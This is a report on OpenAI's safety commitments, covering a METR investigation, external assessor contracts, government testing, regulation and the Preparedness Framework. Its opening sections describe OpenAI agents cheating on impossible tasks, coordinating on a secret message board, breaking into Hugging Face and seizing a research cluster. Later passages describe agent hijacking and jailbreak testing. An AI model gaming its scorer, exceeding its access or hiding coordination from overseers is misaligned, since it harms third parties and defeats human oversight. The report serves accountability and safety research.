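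METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were on the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many of them had been given impossible tasks and had started trying to cheat instead. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the automated scorer worked. Some recognised in their reasoning that this was outside their task but joined in anyway. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

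OpenAI came close to stopping this before it reached another company. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and getting online without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know what this meant or that such a board existed. Security staff rebuilt the affected system, which happened to wipe the board. Testing then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

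Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI had noticed anything. OpenAI began investigating on 19 July after an internal alert, connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and announced on 21 July that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI wrote that the break-in did not reach customer data or its products, but by 19 July the agents had also taken administrator control of one of its research clusters.

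### What METR could and could not investigate

The week after OpenAI's announcement, METR called on AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported. On 29 July METR and OpenAI agreed terms for an investigation of this incident. That evening, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI's offices.

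The investigators had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data, and they stayed six days in total. The extra visits improved the work. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they also got nearly 1,200 transcripts found with a simple search for agents that had used the board. METR checked this set against a random sample of messages and estimated that it covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts included the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators also spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers, whom they described as forthcoming.

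The outside investigators could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had made it unavailable after the incident, and they had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long, so the investigators had to rely on AI to read them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the break-in. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have detected a lie.

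The agreement limited METR to seven questions about what the agents did and why. One of them, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the nature of the hacking test had contributed. METR found that it had, since the impossible tasks pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. The agreement left out:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the agents had got into the compromised systems
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were good enough
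- how the behaviour had arisen in training
- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern

METR's report therefore contains very little about OpenAI's practices, and most of that is in the footnotes. Several researchers told METR that the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May. METR also thought that OpenAI's usual anti-hacking filters, which OpenAI had switched off for the test, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. For safeguards, detection and repairs, the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account, which the security company CrowdStrike and other outside advisers helped check. METR did not see that account before publication and had no mandate to confirm it. OpenAI's account does contain some uncomfortable admissions, including the missed warning in May.

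OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI let METR publish thirty of them and withheld the rest, citing intellectual property. It also removed some background on how the research model was trained and used. METR wrote that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions.

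As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free access to OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 this time. It acknowledged in a footnote that a harsh report might make AI companies less willing to call in outsiders next time, and that this affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and redaction. METR stood by its conclusions and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

A reader commenting on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American plane crashes, and airlines do not choose its questions. It has legal powers that METR lacks, so OpenAI would have had to grant such access and independence without any law requiring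 it. By that measure, METR's visit was a real concession, but it did not cover what the company should have done differently, which an accident board would probably have made one of its main questions.

### The pledge and the firings

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, then pledged to have independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as its employees. On 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to cover and seven principles for them to follow, including one that would give the company time to fix problems before assessors published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

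The Hugging Face incident is a strong argument for this kind of access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the problem, because it began much earlier in development. OpenAI never planned to release the model behind most of the attack.

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. On 8 October they published a letter they had sent to the company's leadership and safety oversight groups. In it, they described how they were fired and said they feared that OpenAI's statements about the firings, inside and outside the company, had damaged a culture in which staff could disagree openly about safety. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in, and to preserve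 the ability to monitor advanced models.

Two of them gave more detail about their own cases, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to the way he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had told him what he had done wrong. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

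OpenAI said of the fired researchers the next morning that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that the company could not do its work without a high degree of trust. A company that trains frontier models has secrets worth protecting, and good intentions would not excuse an employee who gave them away.

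The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because someone can share material with an outside evaluator for the sake of safety and still break a confidentiality rule. The important questions are whether these three shared something without permission, and whether OpenAI would have fired people who did the same for another purpose. OpenAI has not said which policies they broke, what the information was, who received it or whether it did any harm. The researchers have given their side, but outsiders have not seen Korbak's messages to METR or the materials that Balesni shared. ABC News reports no specific allegation against Wang.

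Without those documents, outsiders can't tell who is right. "Sensitive information" could cover a great deal at a company that treats short passages of its models' reasoning as intellectual property. Other employees now know that Korbak, whose job involved talking to METR, says he was dismissed over how he did so. They may well be more careful with the next investigator, even if OpenAI had a good reason to dismiss him.

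### The contracts with the assessors

When OpenAI defended the firings, it said it was still finalising agreements with outside assessors. It announced four on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will study | Terms made public |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
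| Goodfire | What happens inside models as OpenAI trains them | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its priorities within that run; a test of OpenAI's monitoring is to follow |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; no payment; OpenAI approves the staff |

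The organisations are well chosen. Apollo and METR have found problems in OpenAI's models before, and Transluce is a nonprofit that also investigates AI incidents. Goodfire's work is useful too, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought it looked a lot like contract work for OpenAI. It will not add much public scrutiny if its main readers are OpenAI's researchers.

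Assessors get deeper access than outside testers usually do. Depending on the project, they can see training data, source code, monitoring records and unfinished versions of models, but this still falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to that of an employee. Its staff can ask for more access as they work, but OpenAI decides whether they get it.

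OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo's team may speak to. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo cannot publish this unless it finds independent proof or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. These rules protect OpenAI from rumour and misunderstanding, but they also make it very hard for an employee to raise a serious complaint about the company with Apollo in confidence.

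Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, where an assessor might learn what staff were worried about. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also pointed out that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

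The contracts give testers more freedom to publish than OpenAI's earlier ones, which required its written approval before testers published anything. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a cut just because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right essential to the project. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

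The most important restriction on Transluce is that it may publish results only about released models, even though it will study at least one model that exists only inside OpenAI. It could not tell the public what it learned about a model like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit parent. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee. The committee could force changes inside OpenAI, but OpenAI would decide whether to tell the public about them.

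Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots, since nobody had forced OpenAI to do them, but concluded that they did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI's announcement did not mention the pledge, which he read as a sign that the company was backing away from it. The pilots could still grow into what Altman described, and Transluce and OpenAI have agreed that a broader assessment should follow in early 2027. But on 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's pilot, and that Apollo might be unable to determine whether the models can act against their users or whether the safeguards would catch them.

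## Did governments get the insight OpenAI said they should have?

Governments got to test several of OpenAI's finished models before release. They got much less information about its large training runs, and no American law now requires a developer to report one. Yet in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman said that major governments should have insight into training runs "above a certain scale". Testing a finished model lets officials find out what it can do a few weeks before everyone else. If they know about the training run, they can find out months earlier that a company is building something much stronger, while they still have time to respond.

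OpenAI has *partly met* the statement. It gave two governments access to its models though no law required it to, and their testers found flaws that OpenAI then fixed. But in 2024 and 2025 it opposed or tried to soften state laws that would have required it to disclose more, and it did not call for mandatory national rules again until 2026.

### The deal with Britain

In May 2023 Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, and agreed to let British officials test their latest models before release. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), no other country had reached such an agreement. When Sunak announced in June that the companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes", his staff were still trying to work out what that meant.

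The officials first asked for the model weights, which would have let them study a model's inner workings. The companies refused, since the weights were their most valuable property and other governments might ask for them too. The officials dropped the request, which they privately conceded had been a mistake.

They settled for testing models on the companies' own servers. Some researchers worried that a company could watch the tests and adjust its model to pass them, so the companies agreed not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves. The testers would not type in anything classified. To find out whether a model could help someone work with a dangerous virus, they could ask about a harmless one that requires the same laboratory skills.

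By April 2024 the deal seemed to have failed. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, wrote in its newsletter that, according to Politico, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) access to their models before release, and only Google DeepMind had. The Center took this as a sign that companies will not keep safety promises that conflict with their business interests. Some readers of the newsletter doubted that the companies had made such a promise. One went through Sunak's public statements and concluded that the companies had probably made some kind of handshake agreement and violated its spirit, but had not broken a written commitment.

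That is probably the fairest reading of OpenAI's conduct too. TIME found that the companies had negotiated the wording of the 2023 deal but none of the technical details, so OpenAI could be slow without breaching any particular term. The only OpenAI model TIME lists as tested by UK AISI before release is o1, which came out in December 2024, eighteen months after Sunak's announcement. UK AISI had about £100 million in public funding but no legal power to insist on access. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, acknowledged that under a voluntary system it could hardly avoid having to stay on good terms with the companies.

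### The American memorandum

The American agreement was more specific. On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) announced a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to OpenAI's major new models before and after their release. The two sides would also research how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute would suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart.

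A NIST spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the agency would not share the agreement's text because of "commercial sensitivities" (*OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*). The public therefore doesn't know what counts as a major model, how long before a release the institute gets access, or whether OpenAI can stop the institute from publishing a finding. The agreement does not legally bind OpenAI to take part, and OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both governments as "voluntary".

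Altman welcomed the memorandum and said it was important that such testing "happens at a national level". OpenAI made the same argument that month against a bill in California.

### What the test of o1 told them

The two institutes first used this access on o1-preview and o1, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*. They jointly tested o1 before its release on 5 December 2024 and published a long report on 18 December, so outsiders can see what the access involved.

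Each institute ran its own tests, and they discussed their methods and results with each other. The tests covered hacking, biology and software development, and compared o1 with four models already on the market, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent, with software tools and a limited number of steps. Staff from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the American hacking tests, and NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* also credits biologists from two other federal bodies.

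For its main hacking test, US AISI used 40 puzzles from public competitions. In each puzzle, the model had to break into a system and find a hidden string of text, and it got credit if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. UK AISI used 47 puzzles, most of which it had developed privately so that the answers were less likely to be in a model's training data. Experts graded these puzzles by the skill they required, with "apprentice" meaning one to three years of professional experience.

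| Test | Institute | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking puzzles | US AISI | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, technical non-expert level | UK AISI | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level | UK AISI | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models | US AISI | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 57% | 58% |

The institutes concluded that o1 mostly matched the older models and did better only at cryptography, where it solved three puzzles that none of the others could. Even its ten-point lead on the public puzzles amounts to four puzzles out of 40, and many of the gaps in the table could be due to chance. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) give o1's apprentice-level score as 46% in their summary of the hacking tests but 36% in the detailed results. NIST's overview uses 36%.

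US AISI found that o1 answered multiple-choice questions about biology research about as well as the best of the older models. The model did better when it could use specialist software, especially on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI did not release its biology results.

These scores may well understate what o1 could do. The institutes tested an early version that often made mistakes when using tools, and they had to adjust their software to help it recover. They had limited time and spent far less on each task than it would have cost to hire a person. US AISI and UK AISI also warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or suitable for release. OpenAI saw the findings before it released o1, but neither institute had any announced power to delay the release.

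The test gave both governments a useful and fairly reassuring picture of one model. It did not cover how much computing power OpenAI had used to train o1 or what the company was training next. Two days after the report came out, OpenAI announced o3, a much stronger model.

### Testing that led to repairs

The Trump administration renamed US AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. That year, both institutes went beyond measuring capabilities and began breaking into OpenAI's products and telling the company how they had done it.

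In July CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites and does tasks for a user. CAISI had early access and continued testing after the release. It found two security flaws but at first thought OpenAI's other defences would prevent attackers from exploiting them. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker tricks an agent into following malicious instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites they had logged in to. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

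UK AISI began work in May on the safeguards that are meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. It looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning tricks that get past a model's safeguards on a whole range of forbidden questions. OpenAI gave it:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not released
- versions of the models with some protections removed
- internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse
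- the written reasoning of the models that monitor users
- the option of switching off particular defences to test others separately

The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports to OpenAI, which responded by changing its software, retraining some of its filters and correcting settings that had let harmful material through unchecked. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one.

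These details come from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting the collaboration as a success. But NIST and what is now called the UK's AI Security Institute both confirmed the collaboration and referred readers to OpenAI's account. The access was also far deeper than what British officials got in 2023, although, going by OpenAI's list, it still did not include the weights.

All this clearly made OpenAI's products safer, but it did less for oversight of the company, because the institutes were helping OpenAI with problems it wanted to solve. TIME had noted in January that UK AISI could be seen as "a taxpayer-funded helper" to companies worth billions of dollars. Its staff answer that a government cannot hope to regulate a technology it doesn't understand, and that they are building the expertise it will need.

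By May 2026 the US government had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to suit the commerce secretary's instructions and President Trump's AI plan, which put more weight on national security and on competition with other countries. When CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that month, a spokesperson said the arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing and "reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

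NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, and the new agreements allow testing in classified settings. Classified testing resolves one of the questions British officials had in 2023, when they could not use secret information in their tests. NIST doesn't break down the total by company, so the public cannot tell how many of OpenAI's models CAISI has tested or what it found.

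### The missing reports on training runs

For a short time the United States had a rule very close to what Altman had described. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry. The order applied to anyone training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers had to tell the federal government about planned or ongoing training, how they were protecting the work from theft, who held the weights, and how the model did in safety tests.

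Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office. Loesel (2026) writes in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook* that Trump had called the duty to share test results one of Biden's most "radical practices" and thought it would slow innovation and help China. AGORA, a database of AI laws, now lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. OpenAI's reports under the order, if it made any, are not public. OpenAI was not responsible for the repeal, but it could have continued reporting voluntarily and said publicly that it was doing so, as it did with model testing.

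Nothing at the federal level has replaced the duty. The closest equivalent is the European Union's AI Act, which since August 2025 has required developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model's training passes 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must give notice within two weeks of the model reaching that level or of learning that it will, so the notice can arrive during training. This gives the Commission insight into training runs, but OpenAI provides it because the law requires it.

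California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses 10²⁶ operations, but only to decide which developers it covers. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report on how they assessed each new frontier model when they release it. Developers must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. Critics have accused OpenAI of breaking the law, which allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

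SB 53 does not require a company to report that it has started a large training run. The closest requirement is that companies regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and such use may begin well before release.

Training compute is also a poorer guide to what a model can do than it was in 2023. At that time, labs improved models mostly by training them on more data with more computing power, so a count of operations gave a rough idea of how capable the next models would be. Since o1, a good part of the improvement has come from giving a model more time to think when it answers, which a count of training operations doesn't include. OpenAI made a similar point to the White House in March 2025, writing that "until recently" progress had come primarily from training compute and data. A government that wanted the insight Altman had in mind would now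 need to know what a model can do at various stages of training, as well as how large the run is. METR is about to study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run in that kind of detail, and no government has announced anything comparable.

### Thirty days' notice

In June 2026 the federal government began to take much more interest in unreleased models, mainly because they could help hackers. That month Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It opens with a promise not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and the process it sets up is formally voluntary.

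The NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it gives the model to other "trusted partners", which the two sides choose together. Those partners get early access partly so they can strengthen critical infrastructure against attack. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A clause quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* also rules out using this section of the order to create a mandatory licensing system.

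Officials could get some insight into training because, as Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains, a developer may ask the government whether a model still under development is likely to count as covered. But the developer decides whether to ask, and coverage depends on how well the model can hack, regardless of the size of the training run.

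OpenAI went through a very similar process before officials had designed the framework, which was due by 1 August. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, had asked the company to limit GPT-5.6's initial release to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

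OpenAI agreed, and released the model to around 20 companies the next day. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June. OpenAI wrote that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which suggests it had only informed the government, but Axios reported that the government had approved the partners. OpenAI planned a general release within weeks.

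Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, unlike that of Anthropic, which had just had to take models offline under a government order it disputed. Seeing that happen to a rival gave OpenAI good reason to agree to a request. OpenAI also said that it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default". RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quoted that remark and warned that the new restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors.

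The framework remains secret. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank, which is close to the Democrats, argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The government now sees OpenAI's strongest models earlier than it did in 2024 and has some influence over who gets them first. The public knows less about the framework's terms than about those of Biden's order, which was published.

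### From licences to preemption

OpenAI could also have helped governments get this information by supporting laws that required it, and at first it asked for one. On 16 May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should set up an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability. The agency would be able to withdraw a licence from a company that broke its safety standards, and independent experts would audit the models.

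Six days later, Altman and two co-founders called for an agency again, this time an international one to oversee superintelligence, The Decoder noted. OpenAI added that "tracking compute and energy usage could go a long way" towards making this oversight possible, and that individual countries could put such rules into law in the meantime.

The EU was already writing its AI Act, and OpenAI was trying to limit what the law would cover. In a 2022 paper for European officials, the company had argued that GPT-3, the predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, was not in itself a high-risk system. Eight days after his Senate testimony, Altman said in London that OpenAI might have to stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the Act. Two days later, he said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI could hold these positions and still want licences for much stronger systems, since it had always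 said that existing models should not face heavy regulation. It later signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which sets out how a developer can comply with the Act.

California's SB 1047 was a harder test, because it covered future models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down. It would also have had to give the state's attorney general a copy of the plan and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. The bill did not match OpenAI's February 2023 proposals exactly, but no other American bill that got as far at the time came closer.

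OpenAI opposed SB 1047. In August 2024 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government because of the national security implications. Kwon also warned that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers and companies out of California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, criticizes Altman for going from telling Congress that regulation was "essential" to lobbying against "a minor safety provision" in fifteen months. The dates fit SB 1047, though that bill was not minor.

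The argument for federal rules is reasonable. A model trained in one state is available in all of them, federal agencies hold the classified knowledge about weapons, and fifty different sets of rules would be a burden. Altman had asked Congress for a federal agency, so Kwon's letter did not contradict his testimony. But the strength of the argument depends on how likely a federal law is, and Congress was not close to passing one.

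OpenAI weakened its own case in March 2025, two months after the reporting duty ended. Responding to a White House request for ideas, it proposed that federal law override state rules on frontier AI and that companies work with the federal government voluntarily. In the opening pages, OpenAI warned that "layers of laws and bureaucracy" would hold back progress. The plan would have left frontier safety without binding state or federal rules, which is much weaker oversight than a licence that an agency can revoke.

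OpenAI did not campaign against SB 53, Wiener's next bill, as it had against SB 1047. The new bill dropped the audits and the shutdown requirement. But in August 2025 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote to Newsom suggesting that California treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal body such as CAISI. OpenAI had already done both. Its agreement with CAISI is voluntary and secret, so it would have been a poor substitute for a law whose main purpose is to make companies publish information. Newsom signed SB 53 in September without that exemption.

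Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started in 2025 with more than $100 million and wants a single national AI policy in place of state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Brockman gave the money personally, so it was not company policy. But lawmakers deciding whether to sponsor similar bills probably noticed that one of OpenAI's founders was helping pay for a campaign against Bores.

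### The call for binding rules

On 9 September 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the company called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation". In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules, and that democratic standards and independent verification should replace this system. He wanted Congress to act before it adjourned and require common tests, independent assessments, stronger security and incident reports. The rules would apply only to the handful of companies building the most capable models.

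OpenAI had also changed its mind about state regulation. Lehane still preferred federal rules but wrote that states should "fill the vacuum" until Congress acts, and that if enough of them adopt similar laws, Congress can turn these into a national standard. In March 2025, the company had asked for nearly the opposite. He endorsed four California bills, including one to designate independent organisations that can assess AI risks and another to regulate AI auditors. He admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in what AI could do.

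The explanation is plausible, and a company should be able to change its mind when the technology changes. The new position restores most of what Altman had asked for in 2023. But all four bills had already passed the legislature when OpenAI endorsed them, so its support could only influence whether the governor signed them. Lehane also listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois as measures that OpenAI "has supported", which overstates its record on SB 53.

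Altman had wanted an agency that could grant and withdraw licences. Lehane did not ask for one, or propose that developers report large training runs. The closest item on his list is a set of shared measures of how near AI is to improving itself without human help. Governments might learn more from these than from a count of operations if companies had to report the results while a model was still in training, but Lehane did not say whether they should have to.

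## Did OpenAI publish standards for releasing, stopping and withdrawing models?

OpenAI has published fairly detailed standards for releasing a model and much less detailed ones for stopping its development, but none for withdrawing a model that people already use. In February 2023 Altman called for public standards on all three decisions, so OpenAI has *partly met* that call. OpenAI writes and applies the standards itself, and can change them.

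Most of what OpenAI has published on these decisions is in its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version was still the latest in early December 2026, although OpenAI had promised a revision in August.

### How OpenAI decides whether to release a model

The framework covers only what OpenAI calls severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the 2025 version, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

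Each of these has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes an existing danger much worse, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. In biology, for example, a model is High if it could help a novice with basic training create a known biological or chemical threat, beyond any help the tools of 2021 could give. It is Critical if it could help an expert develop a new threat comparable to the most dangerous known agents, or if it could make a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

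OpenAI then goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, to estimate the most that an attacker could get out of it.
2. They put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper tests, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.
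3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways in which severe harm could still happen, the safeguards against each, and how well those safeguards work.
4. The group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or call for stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision.
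6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI can argue that its safeguards against malicious users are good enough by showing that the model refuses to help such users, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. If the concern is that a model might cause harm on its own initiative, OpenAI can show, for instance, that the model can't carry out long tasks alone, that it reliably follows instructions, or that people and other AI systems watch it closely enough to stop it. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for going ahead, though it may leave out details to protect safety or intellectual property.

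The chief executive can reject the advisory group's advice or decide without it. This was already true in 2023, but the board then had a somewhat larger role. OpenAI was to consult the board when appointing the group's members and send the board a monthly report on the risks. Neither rule is in the 2025 version, which gives the committee "visibility into processes" and lets it ask for more.

### What changed between the versions

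| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked categories | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Levels | Low, medium, high, critical | High, Critical |
| Release | Only if the model scores medium or lower with its safeguards in place | A High model may go out once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
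| Further development | Only if the model scores high or lower with its safeguards in place | At Critical, halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards for that level |
| Tests during training | Periodic, including whenever effective compute more than doubles | At a checkpoint that OpenAI chooses, if its forecasts suggest severe risk during development |
| Withdrawal | No rule | No rule, but a review if safeguards seem to be failing |
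| A rival's dangerous release | No rule | OpenAI may lower its requirements, on certain conditions |
| Emergencies | Safety drills, at least yearly as a recommendation | Drills have lower priority |

The change to the release rule is smaller than it looks. In 2023 OpenAI planned to score each model's risk with and without safeguards, and only the score with safeguards would decide whether the model could be released. A model that was high-risk without safeguards could still qualify, for instance if OpenAI offered it only to trusted customers.

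By 2025 OpenAI considered it "flawed" to measure safeguards by rerunning the capability tests. The criticism is fair, because a test of how well a model answers questions about viruses can't show whether OpenAI would notice and ban someone who misused the model. Under the new version, staff assess each safeguard separately.

But the old rule set a clearer limit on the remaining risk. In biology, "medium" meant that the model gave meaningful extra help only to people who were already experts. Now the advisory group has to be "confident" that the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI has not said how small that risk must be.

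Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, made this objection in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He found the new version better organised and welcomed its attention to models that might act against OpenAI while the company uses them internally. But he concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it does not set a level of assurance for the safeguards. He was also moderately worried about the thresholds, especially for cybersecurity.

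OpenAI changed several thresholds, lowering some and raising others. For example, it lowered the threshold for rating a model Critical in cybersecurity. In 2023 a model met it if it could find and exploit unknown flaws in all software projects. Since 2025 it has been enough to do this in "many hardened real-world critical systems".

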